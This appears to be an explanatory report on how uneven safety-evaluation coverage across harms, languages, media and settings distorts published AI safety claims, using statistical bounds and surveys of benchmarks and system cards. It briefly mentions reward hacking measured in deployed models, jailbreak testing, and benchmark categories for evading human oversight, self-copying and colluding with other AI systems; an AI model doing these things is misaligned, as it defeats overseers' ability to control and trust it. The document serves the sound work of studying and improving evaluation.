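# How uneven evaluation coverage distorts the safety claims made about AI systems

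## What evaluation coverage is and how gaps in it affect a safety claim

Companies that build AI systems test them for harmful behaviour before release and publish some of the results. Governments, customers and the public rely on those results to decide whether a system is safe enough to use. No set of tests can check every way a system could do harm. *Evaluation coverage* is the share of the relevant harms, users, languages, media and settings that the tests examine. A company may have thousands of graded answers about one harm in English and none about the same harm in Swahili, and still make a single safety claim for both languages.

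### How testing turns into a claim

An AI model is a trained program, such as the large language models behind chatbots. An AI system is a model inside a product, plus the instructions, filters and tools the product adds. An evaluation is any systematic test of how a model or system behaves, though people disagree about what the term covers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts, describes a narrow view, in which evaluators test only the model and its outputs, and a broad view, which also includes the effects on users and society. The broad view is better suited to discussing coverage, because several gaps would not count as gaps under the narrow one.

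Much of this testing is either benchmarking or red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Red-teaming means probing a system with hostile or unusual inputs to find failures, and the testers can change their approach as they learn. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second *International AI Safety Report* that this freedom has a drawback, because the risks a red team finds depend on who is on it, what instructions they get and how many rounds of attack they make.

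Developers usually report a model's tests and known limits in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers one underlying model under two names; Fable 5 is the version for general use, with extra filters. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests. They sent the model single harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and measured the share of replies that did not help with the harm. They also tested the model in longer conversations. Policy experts wrote a persona with aims and tactics, and a second Claude model generated that user's messages. The tested model passed only if it behaved appropriately throughout.

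Evaluations are first-party when the developer runs them and third-party when anyone else does. The third-party testing of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was narrower than the developer's own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked the safeguards against hacking requests, among other things. METR, an independent evaluator, assessed how far the model could automate AI research. The security company Gray Swan helped run a bounty for jailbreaks, which are inputs or tools that get past a model's safeguards.

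Testing continues less formally after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) commits the company to continue monitoring the harms it tested and to adjust its safeguards. Outside researchers publish their own studies, and users report problems. Later evidence can change a safety claim. In June 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its new model acting against human intentions as "very low". In the system card for the 5.1 versions, it raised that rating to "low", citing newly disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

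A complete safety claim is that a particular system will not cause particular harms under particular conditions, or will cause them only rarely. Public claims usually leave out some of these details. At launch, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use". The evidence that followed mostly concerned hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into rival models. The company referred readers to the system card for its wider set of tests. In context, Anthropic probably meant that it had dealt with the new dangers of an unusually capable model, but someone building a counselling service could reasonably take "general use" to mean more than that.

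OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) similarly describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". The claim compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on deliberately hard conversations, and OpenAI warned in the system card that error rates on its hard test sets do not represent ordinary traffic. For an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also extrapolated from real conversations to estimate that 99.9534 percent of outputs would not break its harassment policy, before counting any safeguards outside the model. A reader who sees only the headline learns neither how a model scored on hard cases nor how often it fails in real use.

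Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that policymakers and users commonly rely on the results in a model's documentation instead of running their own tests. They therefore tend to make decisions without considering whatever the documentation leaves out.

### Five axes of coverage

Coverage varies along at least five axes, one of which is the kind of harm. Testers work from a harm taxonomy, which is a list of harms, and they are unlikely to test for a harm that isn't on it. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations and found that evaluations were lacking for several ethical and social risks.

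Coverage also varies by who is affected and what language they use. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model may behave safely in English and break the same policy in a language with fewer training resources. Anthropic ran its single-request tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, which is a wide range for the field but leaves out Spanish and Swahili. Age matters too, so OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra separately for users under 18.

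Medium is the form of the input or output: text, image, voice, or physical action by a robot. A model that refuses a typed request may comply when part of the request is in an image, so OpenAI separately tests text and images together. Rauh and colleagues found few safety evaluations for media other than text.

Setting is where a model runs. The model may answer in a chat window, work as an agent (carrying out tasks with tools such as a browser) or sit inside another company's product. The same model can behave differently across settings. In Anthropic's long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58 percent of the time through the API, the bare connection that developers use to build products. In Anthropic's app, where a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) guides the model, it did so 96 percent of the time.

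The last axis is the level at which an evaluation measures. Reuel and colleagues separate base-level evaluations, which measure properties of the model itself, such as its output, from people-level and society-level ones, which measure its effects on users and on society. A base-level evaluation can count stereotypes in a model's answers, but showing that those stereotypes contribute to systematic discrimination requires studying the people affected.

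A coverage matrix is a table that crosses harms with users or settings and marks how well testers examined each combination. Each combination is a cell. This one is invented, for an imaginary chatbot:

| Kind of harm | English, text chat | Swahili, text chat | English, voice | English, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Tested well | Tested badly | Never tested | Tested well |
| Advice on self-harm | Tested well | Never tested | Tested, not published | Never tested |
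| Help with fraud | Tested well | Never tested | Never tested | Tested badly |

Four of the twelve cells have good evidence, so coverage is one third if every cell counts the same. If 80 percent of real use is English text chat, weighting each cell by its share of real use (its exposure weight) raises coverage above 80 percent. Both figures are correct, but neither shows whether the chatbot responds safely to a Swahili speaker who asks about self-harm. The table also leaves out level, since every cell covers the model's output rather than what happens to the person afterwards.

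### Four states of a cell

When a developer publishes no safety results for a model, outsiders can't tell whether it ran no tests or ran them without publishing. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day in March 2026 but published a system card only for Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Mahajan argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk and that, to the best of Mahajan's knowledge, OpenAI had released it without any safety evaluations. OpenAI's system card for the earlier GPT-5 described the Pro version as the same model with a setting that runs more computation in parallel. If that is also true of GPT-5.4 Pro, tests of Thinking would apply to it at least in part. But extra computation can also make a model more capable, and tests for dangerous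 abilities need to detect that increase. OpenAI may have checked for it, but outsiders can't know without a published result.

A published score can also mean little, usually because the test has poor construct validity, meaning it does not measure what it is named after. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models were tuned to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Grading can also be unreliable. In a joint exercise by national AI safety institutes, AI graders disagreed with human graders most in Kiswahili (Swahili), Telugu and Hindi, according to *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026). Automatic grading is therefore least reliable in some of the languages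 that already have little evidence.

A well-tested cell has items that resemble the real harm, enough items for a usable margin of error, graders that have been checked against human judgment, and a published result for the public version. These results can become outdated as the system changes. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that small changes to an application, including further training by a customer, can override a model's safety features. Anthropic likewise calls its Fable 5 results a snapshot of early June 2026, because it updates system prompts and filters on a different schedule from its models.

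### Four distortions

Gaps in coverage would do less damage if claims stopped where the tests stop. In practice they bend the claims in four ways.

Readers tend to treat a lack of reported problems as evidence of safety. In the joint exercise, Kenya's AI safety institute contributed the Kiswahili tests, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information by agents. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* treats these tests as serious work but points out that they could easily mislead. Someone who hears that a national institute has tested Kiswahili safety may think the question is settled, even though nobody in that exercise tested harmful content or jailbreaks in the language. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a note that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Bengio and colleagues make the same point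 about red-teaming, where teams with little time or access often miss failures.

An average can hide poor results on harms that were tested with few prompts. If a tester sends 9,900 English prompts and gets 99 percent safe replies, then sends 100 Swahili prompts and gets 60 percent, the pooled score is 98.6 percent. Something similar can happen in real reports. Anthropic's headline figure for Fable 5 through the API is 96.94 percent harmless replies. This is a share of prompts, so policy areas with more prompts count for more, and long conversations are not included. The margins of error suggest that testing was very uneven. They are 0.21 points for the headline figure and 14 points for the long self-harm conversations, which would imply roughly 26,000 graded replies and about fifty conversations if these are ordinary 95 percent intervals. The two scores are not directly comparable, because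 a long conversation gives a model many chances to fail, and Anthropic warns against comparing its long-conversation scores across kinds of harm. Still, the long self-harm conversations produced the most worrying result from the least data, and that result does not affect the headline figure.

Model rankings depend on which harms and settings are tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, had the best overall score of the five Claude models that Anthropic compared on single harmful requests through the API, but it came fourth on disordered eating. In the long self-harm conversations, it ranked first of five through the API and last of three in the app. Many of these differences are small relative to their margins of error, so any one placing is weak evidence, and rankings that show only the order deserve distrust. Rankings also depend on the languages tested. All 46 tests in *aiXamine* (2026),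 a framework for scoring models on safety, security and privacy, are in English, so a ranking built on them covers only behaviour in English.

Developers fix the faults that someone has looked for and found. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the new model suggested substitutes for self-harm more often than before, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, a kind of advice that clinicians dispute. The company rewrote the app's system prompt before release, and the suggestions became less frequent. Such a repair doesn't strictly need a numerical score. Anthropic had only a qualitative review of long conversations about eating disorders, and it adjusted the app's behaviour there as well. But engineers can't fix a fault that appears only in a language or product nobody has examined, so each round of repair can raise the published scores while the untested areas stay as they were. The score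 after a repair is also somewhat weaker evidence about neighbouring harms than the score before it, because the engineers were targeting the behaviour that the test had exposed.

What anyone can honestly claim about the untested cells depends on how the tested ones were chosen. If the gaps fell at random, the tested cells would be a rough sample of the untested ones, and good results on them would give some reassurance about the rest. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that the gaps are not random, because the choice of harms, attacks and settings reflects the team that built the test, while the people who end up using the system are a much wider group.

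## What statistics allow one to say about untested harms

Even a perfect score in a tested cell is compatible with a range of real failure rates. Suppose a system fails on a share p of requests of some kind. The chance that one request goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent requests all go well is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of p for which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time. They solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and get

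p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this limit for small medical trials in which no patient has a given side effect. When the number of patients, n, is above about 30, the limit is close to 3/n, so people call this approximation the rule of three.

After 75 trials with no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 3.9 percent. After 10,000, it is 0.03 percent, or about one failure in 3,300 requests. A service that handles ten million such requests a day could fail about 3,000 times a day and still be consistent with that test result.

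The rule also works for subgroups, and drug-safety specialists apply it by age and sex, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If a tester sends 9,925 English prompts and 75 Swahili prompts and sees no failures, the limit is 0.03 percent for the whole batch but 3.9 percent for Swahili, about 130 times as high.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent random draws from real use. Seventy-five rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 75. It also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 80 percent of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after 75 clean trials rises from 3.9 to 4.9 percent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical studies, recommends that when a study reports no side effects, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for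 them, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

An experiment at OpenAI gives some idea of how much the source of the trials matters. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut real ChatGPT conversations off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They used these replies to predict whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common once the newer model was in use, and compared these predictions with ones based on prompts that had caused trouble before. For the kinds of banned content that both methods covered, and whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions from real conversations got the direction right 92 percent of the time, while those from the troublesome prompts were right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

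Estimates based on real conversations were still inexact. For one form of reward hacking (earning credit in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring), the team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2. Most of that 21-fold error seems to have come from differences between the test setup and the live product. On average, the forecasts of actual rates were no more accurate than a guess that every rate would stay the same. The sample excluded business customers, API traffic, the coding product Codex and chats with attached files, so an upper limit calculated from it would not apply to them.

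### Bounds when some cells are empty

In a cell with no trials, the upper limit is 100 percent, but that limit can still be used in a calculation for the system as a whole.

Suppose tests reach 70 percent of real use, and the system fails 1 percent of the time there. Tested use then contributes 0.7 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The other 30 percent of use contributes nothing if it never fails and 30 points if it always fails, so the overall rate lies between 0.7 and 30.7 percent. *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) gives this as the exact range when researchers know nothing about the missing outcomes. Economists call such a quantity *partially identified*, meaning the data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value.

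More tests of the same kind would not narrow the range. Ten times as many trials in the tested cells would make the 1 percent more precise and leave the range 30 points wide. Testing half of the remaining use would cut the width to 15 points. The only other way to shrink it is to assume something about the untested part:

| Assumption about the untested 30 percent | Lowest overall failure rate | Highest overall failure rate |
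|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 percent | 30.7 percent |
| It fails at most ten times as often as tested use | 0.7 percent | 3.7 percent |
| It fails at most twice as often as tested use | 0.7 percent | 1.3 percent |
| It fails exactly as often as tested use | 1.0 percent | 1.0 percent |

The test results are the same in all four rows, so the drop from 30.7 to 3.7 percent comes entirely from the assumption. Anyone who claims 3.7 percent therefore has to defend a claim about use that nobody has examined. Manski points out that the observed data can't refute an assumption of this type. A developer could run a million more English tests without learning whether the tenfold cap is right. Even if it is right, the failure rate for people in the untested part could average 10 percent, well above the overall 3.7 percent.

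Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, applied the same reasoning to Illinois early in the pandemic, when the state had tested about 0.5 percent of its population. Without assumptions, the possible infection rate covered a range more than 99 percentage points wide. But doctors were mostly testing people who had symptoms or had been near an infected person, so it was reasonable to assume that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. That narrowed the range to between 0.1 and 51.7 percent. The upper bound stayed high largely because the swab tests missed infections, and Manski and Molinari allowed for up to 40 percent of people with negative results being infected. This raised the highest possible infection rate among tested people, and therefore among untested people too.

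The matching assumption for AI would be that untested use is no more dangerous than tested use. This seems much harder to defend than the assumption about the swabs, because developers' repairs lower the failure rate in the cells that have tests, and models may behave worse in the languages that testers often skip. The assumption has some support, since testers often look where they expect trouble.

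Even a range as wide as 0.7 to 30.7 percent helps in deciding what to test next, because almost all of its width comes from the empty cells. Still, a common complaint about these bounds is that they are too wide to use. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes how the statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case analysis of this kind in 1954 and later played it down for that reason. Manski argues that researchers who get a wide range should accept that they can't conclude as much as they would like. Stronger assumptions can narrow the range, but they make the inference less credible, a trade-off he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

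### When a clean test is evidence of absence

Upper limits don't account for what a person believed before the test. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, includes those beliefs in the calculation.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a chatbot has a particular fault, such as giving dangerous advice on self-harm in Swahili. A test detects the fault in 90 percent of the chatbots that have it and never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 chatbots like this one, 200 would have the fault. The test would catch 180 of them and miss 20, and the 800 chatbots without the fault would all pass. Of the 820 that pass, 20 have the fault, so a clean result lowers the probability from 20 percent to 2.4 percent, while the probability stays at 20 percent if nobody runs the test.

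A report may show no failures because the system passed a test or because nobody ran it, but a passed test justifies much more confidence that there are no failures. *Missing data as data* makes a similar comparison, in which a city can be more confident that it has had no burglaries if 99 percent of residents report none than if 10 percent do.

The 90 percent detection rate also needs justification, because it depends on how often the fault appears. If a faulty chatbot gives bad advice in 3 percent of replies, 75 random prompts will expose it with a probability of 1 − 0.97^75, or about 90 percent. If it does so in 0.3 percent of replies, the same 75 prompts will expose it only 20 percent of the time, and a clean result lowers the probability of a fault from 20 percent to just 17. After a clean result, a developer could write "we tested for this and found nothing" in either case.

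Tests in a neighbouring cell can provide some evidence about an untested one. Suppose the probability of a Swahili fault is 20 percent, half of Swahili faults also exist in English, every English fault also exists in Swahili, and the English test never misses a fault. A clean English result then lowers the probability of a Swahili fault to 11 percent. How far faults actually carry over between conditions has to be determined by experiment.

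The 20 percent is also open to dispute. A developer might start at 2 percent and a critic at 60. If a test with a 90 percent detection rate then found nothing, the developer's estimate would fall to 0.2 percent and the critic's to 13, so they would still disagree, but by much less. Without a test, neither has any reason to move towards the other.

### Averages over selected cells

People who want one failure rate for a whole system usually average over the cells that have tests. That average is off by the untested share of use multiplied by the difference between the untested and tested failure rates. If the gaps in testing fell at random, the two rates would be about equal and the error would be small. But if the untested 30 percent of use fails 5 percent of the time and the rest fails 1 percent of the time, the overall rate is 2.2 percent, more than twice the published 1 percent.

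Statisticians use "missing at random" for the convenient assumption that whether an outcome is missing has nothing to do with what it would have been. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. AI developers don't choose their tests at random, and the languages they test most are also those in which they have the most practice at making models behave safely.

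Averages can mislead even when every category of harm has been tested, because benchmarks seldom contain harms in the proportions users ask for them. After reviewing 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) propose correcting for this by multiplying each category's failure rate by its share of real queries. Their worked example takes refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and query shares from WildChat, a public collection of about a million real chatbot queries.

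Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 80.6 percent of the benchmark's sexual prompts and 84.8 percent of its prompts about violence and extremism. Those look like similar results. But sexual content made up 5.93 percent of WildChat queries, and violence and extremism 0.79 percent. Reweighted, the model's failures on sexual content come to 1.15 percent of all queries and its failures on violence to 0.12 percent, a nearly tenfold difference. (One table in the paper swaps the refusal rates of these two categories; the figures here follow the appendix.)

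This reweighting preserves the ranking of models within a single category, where every model's failure rate gets the same multiplier, but it can change the ranking when the categories are added up. Yu and colleagues write that it preserves the ranking, yet two models switch places in their own data. On a plain average over four categories (self-harm, hate, sexual content and violence), Claude 3 Opus refused 85.1 percent of prompts and the smaller Llama 3 8B refused 82.9 percent, so Opus looks safer. Weighted by real queries, Opus fails on 2.00 percent of all queries and Llama on 1.37 percent. Opus did better in three of the four categories but worse on sexual content, which is by far the most common.

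This method better estimates how often users will see a failure, but it has weaknesses. WildChat's users are not typical of all users, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark's prompts about violence may also be much harder or easier than those people send, in which case multiplying its failure rate by the frequency of real prompts about violence gives a misleading estimate. Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. Claude 3 Haiku's reweighted failure rate on self-harm is about 0.001 percent of queries, which would barely affect a total but would still mean about a thousand bad replies a day on a service with a hundred million daily queries.

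To deal with the last problem, the same researchers weight harms by severity in a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave below-standard replies 12.5 percent of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. Yet the estimated monthly burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate depends on rough guesses about usage. Even with perfect data, a regulator might care most about the total burden, while a parent choosing between the two chatbots should care about the rate per reply.

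No weighting scheme can supply a failure rate for a cell that nobody has tested. If an untested cell holds 5 percent of real use, it adds between 0 and 5 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Yu and colleagues suggest borrowing safety margins from engineering, where designers multiply an expected load by a fixed factor. The tenfold cap above is one such margin. They also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the real risk, but a benchmark of deliberately hard prompts can show a higher failure rate than ordinary use.

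### Kinds of harm that nobody has listed

All these calculations start from a list of harms to look for. The Good-Turing method instead estimates how likely the next failure is to be of a kind not yet on the list. It is named after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953.

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen sessions of a coding agent, and 12 of them each contain a kind of failure that appears in no other session. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2 percent. This is because exactly 12 of the 1,000 sessions would show a new kind of failure to someone who had read only the other 999.

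The estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the method to facts that appear only once in a model's training data, restates a guaranteed margin of error of 1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N), where N is the number of draws and γ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 1,000 draws and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 16 percentage points. The error is usually smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible mix of failures, but an estimate of 1.2 percent from 1,000 sessions doesn't rule out a much higher true value.

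The guarantee also requires testers to fix the number of draws in advance, which they rarely do. They check the estimate as they test and stop when it seems good enough, so they tend to stop when it is low by luck. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, worked out an upper limit that stays valid however often testers look. They tried it on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. On average they needed 3,045 sessions to reach even a fairly weak assurance, which was 95 percent confidence that the next session had less than a 10 percent chance of showing a new kind of failure.

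The result also depends on how finely testers divide failures. A team that labels every failure "bad code" will soon stop finding new types. The estimate also covers only the frequency of failures, not their severity. Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm from unseen failures if an event too rare to appear in any sample can do unlimited damage.

Red-teaming tends to break the method's assumptions because red-teamers who find an attack that works try variations on it. The same kinds of failure keep turning up, few kinds appear only once, and the estimate falls even though nobody has looked anywhere else. A team that gets credit only for novel attacks would push the estimate up. Li and colleagues can correct for adaptive testing, but only if the testers know how much more or less likely each task is to come up in real use than in testing, and only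 if that ratio has a ceiling. Drawing one test in ten at random from real use guarantees a ceiling of ten. Red-teamers working from intuition can't state the ratio, and for a cell that had no chance of being tested it is infinite. Good-Turing therefore can't support any claim about a language that never entered the sample.

A shared harm taxonomy causes a similar problem. If ten teams use the same taxonomy and all report the same 30 kinds of failure, the pooled count shows each kind ten times. Because no kind appears only once, the estimated chance of finding a new one is zero, even though the ten teams may have searched little more than one team would have alone.

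*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to a question closer to the coverage matrix. It estimates the share of real use that falls in conditions with fewer than some minimum number of examples, so that a cell with two test prompts counts as a blind spot along with a cell that has none. The minimum is the tester's choice, and the rule of three gives one way to make it: a developer who wants to rule out failure rates above 4 percent needs about 75 clean trials per cell. (With hundreds of cells, some of these limits will be wrong by chance.)

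### A ladder of wordings

Testers can match their wording to their evidence. Yu and colleagues recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", because "probability" suggests that the figure applies beyond the prompts tested. *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, makes suitably restrained claims. It reports that human raters found 13 failures in 360 safety cases, a rate of 3.61 percent with a 95 percent interval from 1.94 to 6.10 percent, and it assigns no safety status to the combinations that nobody rated.

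The wordings below are ordered from the one with the weakest evidence to the one that makes the widest claim. Their numbers come from the examples above, but the details of who tested what are invented.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| No trials in the cell | "Not tested." |
| Prompts that testers wrote or picked, with no failures | "Two Swahili-speaking testers found no failures in 75 prompts of their own." |
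| A fixed test set, with some failures | "The system failed 13 of 360 test cases, an observed frequency of 3.6 percent." |
| A random sample of real use, with checked grading and no failures | "In Swahili text chats in June, the failure rate was below 3.9 percent, with 95 percent confidence." |
| Good samples from part of real use, plus an assumption about the rest | "Bounded under stated assumptions: the overall failure rate is at most 3.7 percent if untested use fails no more than ten times as often as tested use." |

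None of these cases justifies the word "safe" with no harm, setting or rate attached. The tenfold cap in the last row also needs a justification, such as trial results from a few of the untested cells. A developer with only a hunch should give the range as 0.7 to 30.7 percent and mark the remaining cells "not tested".

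## What counts of benchmarks and safety reports show

Several research teams have tried to count the gaps in evaluation coverage. Some collect public tests and sort them by the harm, medium or language they cover. Others read the documents that developers publish with their models and record which harms have results. The two counts can differ because developers ignore many public tests and run others that they do not release.

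### Public tests by medium, harm and language

Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind made one of the earlier large counts. They searched academic databases, the websites of policy organisations and the documentation of well-known models for evaluations published from 2018 to 2023, and kept those used on a generative AI system. They labelled each evaluation by medium, by level (model, people or society) and by which of six broad risk areas it covered.

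Few evaluations looked beyond text. The team found four for audio output and none for video, even though systems could already produce convincing speech and music. Evaluations were especially scarce for malicious use, harm to people's autonomy, and economic and environmental harm. Another 95 evaluations dealt with toxic output and the misrepresentation of social groups, but 23 percent of these measured how models link two genders to occupations. Two older tests, Winogender and Winobias, helped start this practice. Researchers had built them to test how software works out whom a pronoun refers to, but others adopted them as general tests of bias. OpenAI adapted the approach for its system card on the image generator DALL-E 2.

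Some of these gaps have narrowed since 2023. For example, OpenAI has tested text and images together. The search also covered only publications in English, so it may have missed tests described in other languages.

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues counted open datasets, which are collections of test or training prompts that anyone can download. They published a list of 44, asked other researchers for suggestions, and followed the references in each paper until they had 144 text datasets, dated from June 2018 to December 2024. Of these, 59 appeared in 2024, compared with nine in all the years up to 2020. But 113 were entirely in English, and ten were entirely in Chinese. One dataset covered 106 languages by machine-translating its English prompts, while the other 143 together covered 31.

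About half the datasets were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them, and very few came from ordinary chatbot use. Röttger and colleagues worry that the growing number of jailbreak tests may cover skilled attackers but miss vulnerable people who mean no harm. For example, a teenager in distress writes differently from a researcher trying to break a filter.

Research papers are as lopsided as the datasets. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from the main language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2024. It found about ten times as much work on English as on Chinese, even though Chinese has plenty of speakers and training data. Of the papers that studied only English, 50.6 percent never named the language, so readers can easily take their results to be about language models in general.

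Yong and colleagues found their papers by searching abstracts for words such as "safety", and discarded 28 percent as false positives. That kind of search also misses papers on toxicity or bias that never mention safety, so Röttger and colleagues avoided it. The two teams used different methods and both found English far ahead, so the search method probably doesn't explain the result. A later review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), found English still dominant in every category of study.

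### Public tests against lists of risks

To calculate what percentage of risks tests cover, a researcher needs a list of all the risks the tests should cover. For *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues compiled such a list by extracting every risk named in eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China, and in 16 policies from nine AI companies. They found 314 specific risks and grouped them into 45 mid-level categories, such as fraud, hate speech and academic dishonesty.

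They then checked three benchmarks that they considered rigorous. HarmBench covered 12 of the 45 categories (which they round to 26 percent), HEx-PHI covered 23 (51 percent) and SALAD-Bench covered 32 (71 percent). SALAD-Bench combines eight public benchmarks, so a developer who ran all eight would still have missed 13 categories. Twenty-one categories appeared in at most one of the three benchmarks. None of the benchmarks covered non-consensual nudity, discrimination against protected groups, or automated decisions in areas such as lending, housing and criminal justice.

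The absence of discrimination from the benchmarks is odd, because Röttger and colleagues counted 33 open datasets on social bias. The reason may partly be that a stereotype in a chatbot's answer differs from a biased loan decision. But Zeng and colleagues also looked at only three benchmarks, each covering several categories of risk, so their sample couldn't include a specialised bias test. Their percentages describe how much popular general benchmarks leave out, not whether tests exist for the missing categories.

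In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a different list, from the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. It names 13 capabilities (things a model can do, such as hacking) and nine propensities (things it tends to do, such as making up facts). They counted individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide which items on the list each question tested.

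| Item on the EU list | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make up facts | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |

These counts depend on which six benchmarks the team chose, and a different six could have produced a much higher count for biological weapons. The team chose benchmarks that big developers often report, and most of the six test general knowledge or reasoning. They include Humanity's Last Exam, although none of the company documents the team reviewed mentioned it. They leave out SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic both use for biosecurity and which is on the team's own list of commonly reported tests.

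The collection also seems to contain many practice questions. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi and colleagues count 115,700 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects. TIB's catalogue entry, *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) dataset*, lists 15,908 questions in the exam, and TensorFlow's guide to loading the same data, *hendrycks_test*, lists another 99,842 under "auxiliary_train". Together these make 115,750, almost exactly the *Bench-2-CoP* count. If that count included both sets, about half of the collection's 194,955 questions are extra training examples that are not part of the exam. Removing them would greatly reduce the first row of the table, because most of that row's questions came from MMLU, but it would not change the zeros.

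The zeros are believable because a school-style exam is unlikely to include a task in which a model must copy itself onto another computer, but the check on the labelling can't confirm them. Human experts labelled 597 of the questions, and Gemini's labels agreed well with theirs. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. But if none of those 597 questions were about self-copying, the comparison could not show whether Gemini would have recognised such a question. The safest conclusion is that the general benchmarks developers most often report can't support claims about loss of control.

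### Tests for harms that nobody has specified

The lists above contain only harms that someone has already named. To find out how many benchmarks test for other harms, Yu and colleagues sorted 210 safety benchmarks by whether people are aware of the risk and whether they understand it, a scheme known as the Rumsfeld matrix.

| Group | What it contains | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Verified harms that people already watch for | A fixed set of jailbreak prompts | 170 |
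| Known unknowns | Harms that people expect but don't yet understand well | An automated search for new jailbreaks | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems that other researchers have documented but safety testers rarely consider | Worse behaviour on data unlike the training data | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Harms that nobody foresaw | Herd behaviour among several AI agents | 2 |

The imbalance arises partly because someone has to imagine a harm before writing test items and a scoring rule for it, so benchmarks will always be concentrated in the first row. Yu and colleagues counted only benchmarks. Red-teaming and reading real conversations suit the last row better, and two out of 210 would be less worrying if developers did plenty of that work.

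The same study found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks, or 34 percent, came with a clear statement of which risks they cover and which they leave out. The omission is hard to excuse, because such a statement would take little work to add. Users of the other 138 have to work out the gaps themselves, and many probably never try.

### What developers report at release

A public test affects a safety claim about a model only if someone runs it on that model. Röttger and colleagues read what developers had published about the 50 highest entries on a popular chatbot leaderboard in July 2024, which corresponded to 29 model releases. Developers had reported at least one numerical safety result for 16 of the releases and none for the other 13, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o, the strongest model at the time.

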